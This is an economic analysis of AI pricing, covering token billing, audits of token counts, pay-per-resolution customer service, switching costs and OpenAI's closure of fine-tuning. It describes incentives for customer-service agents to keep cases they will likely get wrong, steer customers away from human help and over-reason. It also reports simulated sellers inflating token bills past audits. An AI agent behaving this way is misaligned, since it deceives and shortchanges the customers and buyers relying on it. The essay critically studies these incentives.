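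But the monopolist wouldn't leave its price unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the price increases revenue and reduces the computing it has to pay for, so it should keep raising the price until customers become more sensitive and e is above 1, where shorter answers would be more profitable. Charging by the token therefore makes long-winded models more profitable only when something holds the price per token below what the seller would like to charge.

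Rivals' published prices may do this. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI launched that model in September at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same prices Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. By mid-November both companies' newest models cost $8 and $40. Customers can compare such prices in seconds on sites like Dilmegani's *LLM Pricing*, which tracks more than 160 models. But to compare how many tokens each model needs, they have to run their own work through both.

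Customers may therefore respond strongly to the price per token and weakly to the number of tokens. If a seller loses only half a per cent of its tasks when it makes them 1 per cent longer, longer work pays, even when competition on token prices is fierce. Competition rewards efficient agents when customers compare the cost of finished jobs, but it can reward agents that use more tokens than necessary when customers compare only token prices.

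OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. These claims suggest that enough customers consider the cost of a whole job to make using fewer tokens a selling point. But OpenAI also sells the same models for a flat fee, where using fewer tokens saves it money, so per-token pricing can't fully explain its efforts to reduce token use.

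The price of cached input is better evidence of competition over long jobs. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached input for GPT-6 Astra at $1 per million tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut that price by 60 per cent but its other token prices by only 20 per cent. The price of the 100-step job fell from $15 to $8, which is still more than Anthropic's $6.

Total use is a poor guide to the size of e. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI use in China has grown a thousandfold to more than 140 trillion tokens a day. But models improved during that growth and people found new uses for them, so lower prices can't explain all of it. A price change for an unchanged model would be a cleaner test. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end on 30 November 2026, which would let the company compare use before and after. The result would still be hard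 to interpret, because OpenAI sells the newer GPT-6 Sol for half the promotional price and many customers might switch to it.

### Paying for attempts the customer never sees

Some of the work behind an answer never reaches the customer. A coding service might write several versions of a program, test them and deliver one. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares a seller that bills for all of this hidden work with one that charges a fixed price per answer. It sets the two prices so that the average bill on a reference workload is the same.

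Extra attempts are worth making if

v × Δq⁺ > d × Δq⁻ + ℓ × Δτ + ΔC.

On the left, v is the value of a correct answer and Δq⁺ is the increase in the chance of getting one. On the right, d is the harm from a wrong answer, Δq⁻ is the increase in the chance of getting one, ℓ is the cost of waiting, Δτ is the extra wait and ΔC is the cost of the extra computing. Suppose that with more attempts the service gives up less often, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points and of a wrong one by 1 point. A wrong answer does $10 of harm, the extra wait costs 10 cents and the extra computing costs 30 cents. The right-hand side is then 50 cents, so the extra attempts are worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than $10.

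Metered pricing leads sellers to do too much hidden work on low-value tasks, and fixed pricing leads them to do too little on valuable ones. A metered seller that profits from each attempt will make extra attempts even when a correct answer is worth only $5, as long as the customer still buys. A seller that charges a fixed price and pays for its own computing won't make those attempts even when a correct answer is worth $1,000.

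Feng and Stiller measured how accuracy, delay and computing changed with the number of attempts on 106 programming tasks, using five model deployments. For the three with published prices, the customer's metered bill grew faster than the cost of computing in every configuration. A firm that owned its computers would therefore have profited from extra attempts whether or not customers needed them. Their model holds prices fixed and leaves out rival sellers, so it is better at describing this incentive than at predicting what firms will do.

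Who pays for the computers also matters, because many model developers rent theirs from a cloud company. If the cloud company receives a share of the customer's bill and decides how many attempts to make, cheaper computing can lead it to make attempts that cost more than they are worth. Suppose extra attempts are worth 10 cents to the customer and add 30 cents to the cloud company's income, but cost it 40 cents, so it doesn't make them. If a new technique cuts their cost to 20 cents, the company will make them, spending 20 cents to produce 10 cents of value.

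### Can customers trust the count?

A customer who pays for hidden tokens has to trust the seller's count. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can act in its own interest where the other can't observe it.

The token count can be wrong even when the customer sees all the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest seller could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. Competition may increase the temptation to overcharge. A seller that advertises a price 10 per cent below its rival's and overstates its counts by 11 per cent collects about the same amount per answer and attracts more customers.

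They also asked whether it would help to make sellers reveal the probability the model gave each possible next token. Customers could then reject a split that the model would never have produced. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, but a seller can overcharge without finding the longest one. In simulations with 600 prompts and a small open-weight Llama model, a seller using a simple method could overcharge customers by up to 11.2 per cent when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens. With two narrower ranges, the figures were 1.8 and 0.28 per cent. The simulations used a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually varied, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to routine work.

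Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight letters however a seller splits it into tokens, so misreporting the split earns nothing. They prove that, among prices that add up over the tokens, only those based on characters have this property. If a token averages four characters, a seller could replace $40 per million tokens with $10 per million characters and keep the same average margin. The seller would earn less than before on text that breaks into many short tokens. The proposal works for text the customer can read, but nobody outside the company can count the characters in hidden reasoning. Charging by the character also doesn't stop a seller from training its model to write more.

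Another remedy is an audit. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed one for an outside auditor with access to the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that text and subtracts this from the number the seller reported. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each time by

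1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens),

where λ is a small number that sets how fast evidence builds up. An honest seller's score has no tendency to rise. The auditor accuses a seller whose score passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest one below 5 per cent. With the λ of 0.07 used for the Llama model, a seller that added exactly one token to every answer would pass 20 after 45 answers. In the simulations, where the excess varied, the audit caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers. It accused none of the honest ones in 150 runs for each of three models.

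Hoque and colleagues then showed that a seller who knows how an audit works can get around it. They tested the Artola Velasco audit and two others meant for hidden reasoning. A simulated seller overstated its total count by 50.85 per cent without being detected by the Artola Velasco audit. The figure was 247 per cent against an audit that predicts the length of hidden reasoning from the question and answer, and averaged 1,469 per cent against one that checks whether the reasoning looks relevant, which turns a correct bill of $100 into $1,569.

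In all three audits, much of the evidence comes from the seller. Hoque and colleagues suggest having secure hardware count the tokens and sign a receipt, but they didn't build this system, and its cost at scale is unknown. The receipt would settle disputes about visible text, but for hidden reasoning it would also have to prove that the model produced those tokens while answering. A cheaper step is to choose the test only after the seller has submitted its evidence. In one audit, 73 per cent of fabricated reasoning passed without this step, and at most 28 per cent passed with it.

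All of these dishonest sellers were simulated. The experiments show that a seller could inflate its token counts and that customers would struggle to notice, but they provide no evidence that any real seller has done so. A large company would also risk lawsuits and losing its biggest customers if an employee revealed the practice.

An accurate token count doesn't show that the work was needed. Hoque and colleagues exclude what they call honest over-reasoning, where the model produces every token on the bill but could have managed with fewer. A seller can legally cause this through the way it trains a model, and an audit of token counts wouldn't detect it. Over-reasoning matters more than fraud to the question of which capabilities firms build.

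### Budgets, caps and cheaper models

Customers have some control over how long a model works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and a limit of 128,000 output tokens per request. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limit but rejects requests to switch reasoning off. Filling its context window would cost about $22 at standard speed, including the surcharge for long requests. That is a useful ceiling for a single request, but an agent can make thousands, so customers also need a limit on the whole job.

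A fixed budget also means the seller gains nothing from longer work, which is the case where e equals 1. A customer who spends $1,000 a month on Claude Fable 5.2's output buys 25 million tokens whether a task takes 100,000 tokens or 200,000. If the customer moves its budget to whichever model completes more tasks, the seller earns more with a brief model than with a long-winded one.

Customers who pay by the token can run out of budget early. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding by April, according to ZURB's *Your Model Choice Just Became a Budget Decision*. Meta closed an internal leaderboard of token spending after it was on course to spend billions during the year. A hard cap on spending can stop an agent halfway through a job, leaving the customer with a bill and unfinished work.

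Sending easy tasks to cheaper models can save far more than shortening each one. OpenAI charges a hundred times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current text model. A company that moved 80 per cent of its tokens from Astra to Luna would cut its bill by 79 per cent. ZURB describes a similar split between companies, with closed models used for the hardest work and open ones taking over everyday tasks. This fits the example above, in which lighter users were the first to switch to an open model.

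Customers can save money without knowing in advance which tasks are easy. Suppose a task costs $1 on Astra and 1 cent on Luna. A customer who tries Luna first and sends only the failures to Astra saves money if Luna fails less than 99 per cent of the time. But someone has to recognise the failures. If checking each of Luna's answers takes 50 cents of an employee's time, the customer saves only if Luna fails less than 49 per cent of the time, and a failure that the employee misses may cost more than the $1 for using Astra.

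## Charging by the result: how the definition of success steers autonomy

A company that pays by the token pays even when the model fails, and then pays an employee to check which results are successes. Under outcome-based pricing, the seller bears the cost of failure, but someone still has to judge whether a result is a success, and the seller's income now depends on that judgment.

Charging by the result is most developed in customer service, where a seller supplies AI that a buyer, such as a shop or bank, uses to answer its customers' questions.

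### What counts as resolved

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 for each request its agent resolves, on top of a $49 monthly plan that includes the first 50. The company counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that an answer helped or writes nothing for 24 hours after the agent's last answer. It acknowledges that this includes customers who leave in frustration without asking for more help. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, the company cancels the charge.

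Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin in September, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Salesforce's own Help Agent, on sale since July, has different billing rules, which Martin describes in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Salesforce charges $2 for a conversation if the customer and the agent exchange at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and the customer does not ask for a person. Explicitly positive feedback makes the conversation billable even if the customer asked for a person.

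Salesforce promised in its announcement not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal rules, that is true only if the customer complains or asks for a person before leaving. Martin asked about someone who closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor. A Salesforce executive replied that the company can't see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next.

Under its new meter, Atlassian charges $1 per resolution, with discounts for bulk purchases, according to *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*. For a resolution to count, the agent must give a complete answer, and a language model then judges whether it resolved the request. *About customer service agent resolutions* excludes conversations in which the agent hands over to a person, creates a task for staff or says it cannot help.

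| | Fin | Salesforce | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $2 | $1, or as little as $0.85 in bulk |
| Who decides | Fin, by fixed rules | Salesforce, by fixed rules | Atlassian's language model |
| Customer goes silent after an answer | Resolved after 24 hours | Resolved after two hours, or ten minutes by phone | The model judges |
| Customer asks for a person | No charge | No charge, unless final feedback is positive | No charge if the agent hands over |

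In each case, the seller's own rules or software determine whether the buyer must pay. The terms also base success on the conversation, so a customer who believes a wrong answer can easily count as a success.

### Why efficiency and autonomy both pay

A seller's profit per conversation is

r × p − k,

where r is the share of conversations it can bill as resolved, p is the fee and k is the average cost of running the AI, including its failures. Fin reports that its agent resolves 76 per cent of queries without a human, so at $0.99 each it collects about 75 cents per conversation. If it cuts its computing cost by 10 cents, it keeps all 10, whereas a seller that charges by the token could lose revenue. Raising the share resolved from 76 to 86 per cent is worth about the same.

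Fin seems to have counted on its costs falling. It expected each resolution to cost $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Its chief executive says it later reached the profit margins of an ordinary software company. Language models became much cheaper for everyone in those years, so the pricing may not have caused the savings, but it let Fin keep them.

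Sellers also profit, up to a point, from agents that maintain themselves. An agent that updates its own answers when a shop changes its returns policy will resolve more requests and need fewer of the seller's staff to look after it. But if 1,000 people a month ask about the same confusing invoice, an agent that got the invoice redesigned would save the buyer $1,000 a month in fees, which the seller would lose.

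### Handing a case to a person

A seller paid by the resolution also loses its fee when its agent passes a case to a human. Suppose that the fee is $1 and a human, who always gets the answer right, costs the buyer $3 per case. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and an error costs the buyer $20. If the AI keeps the case, the buyer's expected cost is

$1 + 0.2 × $20 = $5.

The buyer would prefer to pay $3 for the human to handle the case. But if a case with an unnoticed error still counts as resolved, the seller earns $1 when the AI keeps the case and nothing when it hands the case to the human.

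The AI would be more useful if it could tell which cases it was likely to get wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 750 are easy and the AI gets 96 per cent of them right. The other 250 are hard and it gets only 32 per cent of them right, so its overall accuracy is 80 per cent.

| | Buyer's cost | Seller's fees |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps every case | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Humans handle every case | $3,000 | $0 |
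| AI hands over the 250 hard cases | $2,100 | $750 |

Teaching the AI to recognise hard cases and hand them over would save the buyer $2,900 compared with letting it keep every case. The seller would lose $250 in fees, so by the profit test it would not do this even if development were free.

A buyer who knew the error rate would rather use humans for everything than an AI that keeps every case, so the seller would earn nothing until it trained the AI to hand hard cases to humans. The seller gains from keeping those cases only while the buyer underestimates how many the AI gets wrong.

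The same fee rewards an agent that talks customers out of asking for a human. Atlassian warns companies against judging AI by "containment", the share of conversations it handles without a human, and tells them to measure resolution instead. Its own charge depends on both, since the agent has to avoid a handover and the language model has to judge the issue resolved.

Fin has removed part of the conflict. It charges the usual $0.99 when its agent follows a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handover to a human, such as collecting the details of an insurance claim. If the seller in the example earned $1 for each of the 250 hard cases it handed over, it would collect the full $1,000, and the buyer's total cost would be $2,350. But the buyer has to describe those cases in advance. Fin earns nothing when its agent hands over a conversation because the customer seems frustrated.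 If it charged for every handover, it could collect fees for passing on work it hadn't attempted.

In sales, the price can depend on how the software classifies a potential customer. Intercom lists a charge of $9.99 when Fin marks a potential customer as qualified under the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it marks them as unqualified. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, and Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin marks someone as qualified.

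### Effort goes where the pay is

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why paying for results can make work worse when an employer can measure only some of it. In their model, a worker divides attention between several tasks. If the tasks are equally tiring, a bonus for measured results on one draws attention away from the others. A factory worker paid per item may neglect quality or misuse the machines. Teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on curiosity and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

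Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of output and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

An AI developer faces a similar choice about how to use its engineers' time. Suppose a week spent getting the AI to handle more cases without humans would bring in 1,000 extra fees a year, or $1,000. A week spent teaching the AI to spot its own errors would instead send humans 500 cases a year that the AI now gets wrong. The buyer would save $9,000 a year, because each of those cases would cost $3 for a human to handle instead of a $1 fee plus $20 for the error, but the developer would lose $500 in fees. The developer will choose the first project unless the buyer can observe errors or pays for fewer of them.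 Unlike the worker in the model, the developer could hire more engineers and do both projects, but the second would still lose it money.

The seller's reputation limits this. A bank that discovers its customers have been getting wrong answers may not renew its contract, and losing the account would cost the seller far more than it gained in fees. The limit is stronger for errors that produce complaints than for those that customers never discover.

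### Delays, refunds, samples and penalties

A seller can wait before charging. CMOtech Asia reports that Zendesk, another customer-service company, charges for a resolution only if nobody reopens the query within three days. This wait catches a password reset that didn't work, but it may miss a wrong answer about tax that nobody notices for a year. It can also miss customers who give up or ask again somewhere else.

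Refunds of the kind Fin gives are usually too small to change the seller's choice. Even if the seller in the example had to return its $1 fee after every error, it would still collect an average of 32 cents on each hard case it kept and nothing on each one it handed over. For each error, the buyer would lose $20 and get back $1.

A penalty can be more effective. If every error cost the seller $1.50, including the returned fee, it would lose an average of 2 cents on each hard case and would do better to hand it over. But if only one error in ten were detected, each detected error would have to cost the seller $15 to create the same incentive.

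Penalties can also be too high. If the seller had to refund the fee and pay the full $20 for every error, it would hand over to a human a case that its AI had a 95 per cent chance of getting right. The expected harm from keeping that case is $1, whereas a human costs $3. The seller is too cautious because it bears the whole cost of an error but receives only a third of what the buyer saves on human labour.

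The buyer can look for errors by checking a sample of conversations. If each check costs as much as having a human handle the case, checking one in ten adds an average of 30 cents per conversation, nearly a third of the fee. A sample gives a good estimate of common errors but will probably miss a disastrous answer that the AI gives once in 10,000 conversations. A reviewer who reads only the conversation may also be unable to tell whether a promised refund arrived.

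AI can do the checking more cheaply. Zendesk (2026) says that a separate evaluation model confirms every resolution it charges for. This should catch some bad answers, but Zendesk runs both models and earns more when the evaluator approves the agent's answers. An evaluator chosen by the buyer would avoid that conflict, though it might miss the same errors as the agent, and the buyer would have a reason to prefer one that rejects good answers, because the buyer would then pay less.

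The seller needs protection too. Martin points out in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* that users could repeatedly claim to be dissatisfied, leaving Salesforce to pay for the computing without earning a fee. Salesforce told Martin that if a buyer disputes a charge, it can provide transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. Transcripts can settle that, but they often can't show whether the answer solved the problem.

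### Adoption, and the return to seats and credits

Outcome-based pricing is growing but remains a minority practice. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey of AI builders by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which 23 per cent used it, up from 18 per cent six months earlier. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports a survey of 830 people who make decisions about business software, in which 18.7 per cent of companies used outcome-based pricing and 17.1 per cent paid per user. The per-user figure is surprisingly low for such a common way of charging, so the survey may have defined its categories narrowly.

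Large sellers are also trying outcome-based pricing. OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support requests, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026) describes plans without seat fees that Zendesk introduced in November, in which buyers set a budget for outcomes and Zendesk evaluates each outcome.

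Decagon sells customer-service agents by the conversation or, at a higher rate, by the resolution. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, its director of product, Jiang (2024), reports that the vast majority of buyers chose to pay by the conversation because they wanted predictable bills and no arguments over whether an upset customer who left counted as resolved. Jiang adds that a seller paid this way has no reason to avoid difficult cases. The fee is the same for hard and easy cases, but the seller still saves computing by giving up early and earns a second fee if the customer has to start again. Decagon could test how much the pricing matters by comparing handovers and repeat contacts for similar buyers under the two plans.

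Charging per resolution makes bills hard to predict because they rise as the AI improves. A buyer with 10,000 conversations a month would pay $4,950 at $0.99 per resolution if the AI resolved half of them, and $7,524 if it resolved 76 per cent. If human labour costs $3 per case, the additional 2,600 resolutions would save the buyer $7,800, but only if it could reduce its staff or give them other useful work.

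Salesforce has tried several ways of charging for its AI agents. It first charged $2 per conversation, then added credits in May 2025. Salesforce explained that a single price suits some repeatable uses but not a buyer with many uses that differ in value. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reports that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, pointed to a return to per-user pricing because customers wanted predictability. Salesforce also offers unlimited use of its agents for a fixed fee over two or three years and accepts losses on some of these deals, according to Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors*. More companies are using credits too. SaaStr cites an index of 500 software and AI companies in which the number using credits rose from 35 to 79 in a year.

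### Why open-ended work is harder to sell by the result

Customer service suits outcome-based pricing because requests are short, numerous and fairly similar, and many failures show up within days. A seller with 1,000 separate requests, each with an 80 per cent chance of earning $1, can expect $800 and will usually earn within about $25 of that. A seller with one large project that has an 80 per cent chance of earning $1,000 also expects $800, but it will receive either $1,000 or nothing. The second seller could spread the risk over many projects, but if each is different, it has little evidence for estimating its chances on the next.

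A broad goal is also hard to write into a contract. If a company asks an agent to improve its billing program, the seller could charge when the program passes a set of tests. The seller would then have reason to favor passing the tests over producing code that people can understand and change later, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The seller could instead take a share of the savings after a year, but those also depend on what the company's staff do with the program. And if the company changed its mind halfway through, the two sides would have to renegotiate what counted as success.

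Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating easily measured tasks from the rest and giving stronger incentives only for the measurable ones. Atlassian prices its AI similarly, charging per result for customer requests and per credit for general chat and its coding agent. Charging per result therefore gives firms a strong reason to build agents that work alone on narrow, checkable tasks, but much less reason to build ones that decide for themselves how to reach a broad goal. To sell broader work per result, a firm has to break it into pieces that a buyer can check.

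## Fine-tuning, memory and switching costs: who keeps what a system learns

An AI agent that has answered a shop's customers for a year may have stored a lot about the shop's products, its returns policy and common questions. If the shop changes supplier, it may have to teach a new agent all of this again. A switching cost is the money, time, data or learning that a customer loses by changing supplier, and it lets a seller charge more than its rivals whether it bills by the month, the token or the result. Sellers therefore have a motive to build systems that learn from their users, though the motive is weaker if departing customers can take the learning with them.

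### A bargain at first, a higher price later

*The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) studies two firms that compete for the same customers over two periods. Customers who change firm in the second period face a switching cost, so each firm can charge its existing customers more. Both firms expect this, so they cut their prices in the first period to win customers. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

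Suppose two firms offer equally good assistants for $20 a month, which just covers their costs. A user has taught one of them about their work, and teaching the other would take $120 worth of time. If the current seller charges x dollars a month more than its rival, staying costs the user an extra 24x over two years, while leaving costs $120. The user stays as long as

24x ≤ 120,

so the seller can charge up to $5 a month extra.

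Each firm would give away up to $120 to win a new user, for instance by making the first six months free. In the simplest models, this discount equals the later surcharge, so customers pay the same in total as if switching were free. Customers do worse in most models, because firms concentrate on the customers they already have and don't compete hard for their rivals', and because customers respond less to a low introductory price when they expect to pay more later. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though the few laboratory experiments suggest that switching costs raise profits.

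The $5 is an upper limit. A rival that expects to earn $60 from the user in later years could offer that much as a reward for switching, and the current seller could then charge only $2.50 a month extra. Instead of raising the price, the seller can use its advantage to tighten usage limits or let its model fall behind the rival's. Lock-in, where a customer's switching cost exceeds the gain from a better offer, therefore weakens the incentive to improve a product in the same way as Adobe's cancellation fees.

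A firm with many existing customers gains the most from adding a feature that locks them in. If it has a million subscribers, it could collect up to $120 million from them over two years without having paid for their loyalty in advance. A new firm would have to spend much of that on discounts. But a seller that charges everyone the same price can't raise it for locked-in customers without deterring new ones. Klemperer finds that firms with many customers tend to set higher prices in this situation, which lets a newcomer attract people who have no supplier yet.

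### Learning that the user can take along

A system that learns from its user raises the switching cost only if some of the learning stays behind when the user leaves. Let L be the cost of teaching a new system from scratch, m the share of the learning that the user can take along, and t the cost of moving it. The switching cost is then

(1 − m) × L + t.

If L is $120, a user who can't take any of the learning when they leave faces a switching cost of $120. A user who can take three-quarters of it by spending $6 worth of time faces a switching cost of $36, made up of $30 in lost learning and the $6 of time. That supports a surcharge of $1.50 a month. If the user can take all of it for the same $6 of time, the surcharge falls to 25 cents a month.

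The assistant's value V to its user is the same in all three cases, but the part of revenue R that comes from the user's difficulty in leaving differs. A seller may still build memory that users can take elsewhere, because they might otherwise choose a rival whose assistant has memory, though the seller can't expect to charge much extra for it once rivals offer the same.

With a flat fee, memory can pay for itself by reducing cancellations. In the invented $20 plan from earlier, a fall in monthly cancellations from 5 to 4 per cent made each light user worth $70 more. If memory caused that fall, and rereading the stored notes added 200,000 tokens a month at $2 per million, the seller would still gain $60 per light user. Some users would stay because the assistant had become more helpful and others because leaving had become harder, but the seller would earn the same from both.

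Sellers can also learn from all their users together. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, compare this with learning from each user separately. Google Maps uses data from all its drivers to improve traffic predictions for everyone, while a Nest thermostat adapts to one household. In the paper's model, two firms compete on price over many periods, and each firm's product becomes more valuable as it gathers data, up to some limit. Other things being equal, the firm that wins customers earns more if it learns from all of them together than if it learns from each separately.

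A two-year example shows why. One seller's assistant has finished learning, and a rival's would need a year to catch up. Using an assistant that hasn't learned costs a person $60 a year in worse service. If assistants learn from everyone together, one person who switches to the rival teaches its assistant almost nothing, and so loses $60 in each of the two years. The established seller can therefore charge an extra $60 a year, or $120 over the two years.

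If each assistant learns only from its own user, a customer can switch to the rival's assistant for the first year and let it learn from them. They lose $60 that year, but by the second year the two assistants suit them equally well, and competition removes the $60 surcharge they would otherwise pay. To keep the customer from leaving, the established seller cannot charge anything extra in the first year, so it collects only $60 in total. This gives firms a reason to put more effort into learning from all customers together than from each one separately.

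In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, with either kind of learning alone, competition always selects the firm that is best for society, even if both firms sell below cost for a time. When products learn in both ways, customers may all end up with the worse one. Each customer wants the product that others will choose, because it will improve the most and be hard to leave later. If everyone expects the others to choose the worse product, they may all choose it too.

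### Three arrangements

What a system learns from a customer can end up in the seller's memory store, in a model the seller trained and hosts, or in weights the customer holds.

| | Who holds the result | What the customer can move | Who earns from later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stored by the seller | The seller | Notes that the seller lets the customer export | The seller |
| Fine-tuning on the seller's machines | The seller | The training examples, but not the trained model | The seller |
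| Weights held by the customer | The customer | The whole model, to any suitable machine | Whoever supplies the computers, which may be the customer |

A customer who fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's machines can use the model but never receives its weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired responses, though OpenAI recommends starting with 50. OpenAI trains a model on them and returns a name beginning with "ft:", which the customer's software uses to call the model on OpenAI's machines.

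The customer keeps the training examples, which are often the expensive part. Suppose a company spends $20,000 collecting examples, $500 on training and $5,000 on tests. Moving to another seller's model would cost about $5,500, because the company can reuse the examples. A customer who holds the weights could move the same model to a different host for little more than the cost of checking that it still works, but changing to a different model would still cost about $5,500.

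Handing over more would be technically easy for sellers. Microsoft fine-tunes models on its Foundry platform using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights form large grids of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can leave the original unchanged and train two narrow grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the two gives a correction to add to the original. The narrow grids contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as the original, so the result of a customer's training fits in a small file. But the file is useless without the model it corrects, which makers of closed models don't release.

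### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is withdrawing from the fine-tuning business. In May 2026 it began closing in stages its "self-serve" platform, which let customers start training jobs without negotiating a special contract. It also set dates for shutting down the models customers had tuned. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the October date.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
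| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model for 60 days could no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled end of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, and their tuned versions with them |

A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January deadline can use the tuned model for little more than a week. According to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, customers could still tune only o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1 when OpenAI announced the closure. If so, most customers will probably have no tuned OpenAI text model left after 14 January. The same developer asked whether the money spent on tuning had been wasted.

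The closure is hard to explain as a way of locking customers in. A tuned model that customers can't take elsewhere ties them to its seller, and OpenAI once tried to attract such customers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* offered a million free training tokens a day at launch, the kind of introductory offer Klemperer describes. Closing the service removes much of that tie. Suppose adapting a company's software costs $5,000 for OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, and $6,000 for a rival's model. While the tuned model still works, moving to the rival costs $6,000 more than staying. Once OpenAI shuts it down, moving to the rival costs only $1,000 more than moving to Luna.

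OpenAI has made at least one other choice that reduces lock-in. It scheduled a 30 November shutdown for a feature that stored customers' prompts, and it tells customers to move the prompts into their own software. Prompts in a customer's own files are much easier to use with a rival's model.

Cost is a more plausible explanation. Customers who tune a model have a reason to stay with that version and refuse OpenAI's newer models as well as its rivals'. OpenAI then has to keep old models running for them and maintain the training platform. A developer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI might bring tuning back once it had spare computing power, and another in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the company wanted to save money. These are outsiders' guesses, but they fit the limits on computing that led sellers to restrict other products this year.

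Safety might also have played a part, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as a later section explains. But OpenAI let existing customers keep training models for eight months, which would be odd if it thought fine-tuning was urgently dangerous. It also didn't mention safety in the part of its emailed explanation to developers that Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompts are now "cheaper and faster", and that it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning.

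### Does a better model reduce the need for fine-tuning?

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's pricing model, described in the section on charging by the token, can test OpenAI's explanation. As before, b is the quality of the basic model, θ combines the value and number of a customer's tasks, and the sensitivities α, β and γ measure how strongly accuracy responds to input, output and the quality of the tuned model. Bergemann and colleagues show that fine-tuning is worth its cost only if θ is above

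b^(1 − α − β − γ) × (c₁/α)^α × (c₂/β)^β × (c₃/γ)^(1 − α − β),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of an input token, an output token and a fine-tuning token.

If all three sensitivities are 0.2, the exponent on b is 0.4. Doubling the quality of the basic model then multiplies the threshold by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. For tuning to remain worthwhile, a customer who was just at the old threshold would need tasks worth 32 per cent more each, or 59 per cent more tasks of the same value.

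The 32 per cent is the net result of two effects. A better basic model leaves less for fine-tuning to add, which would raise the threshold by 74 per cent if customers kept buying the same number of tokens. But each token also does more on a better model, so customers buy more of them. The improvement from fine-tuning then applies to more work, which offsets part of the increase in the threshold.

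The model supports OpenAI's explanation if costs stay the same, but costs have been falling. With the same sensitivities, halving the cost of input and output tokens lowers the threshold by 24 per cent, which cancels the effect of doubling b. If the cost of fine-tuning tokens halves as well, the threshold ends up 34 per cent below where it started, and more customers should want to tune. In this model, better AI models reduce the need for tuning only if their quality rises fast enough relative to the fall in costs.

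The result also depends on the assumption that fine-tuning adds to a model's quality in the same units as the seller's own improvements. This assumption fits customers who fine-tune a model to follow a format, because a better model may do so without fine-tuning. It fits much less well when a company wants to teach a model from its private records, because OpenAI's improvements don't include those records and a more capable model might even make better use of them. If fine-tuning multiplied the base model's quality instead of adding to it, doubling that quality would lower the threshold.

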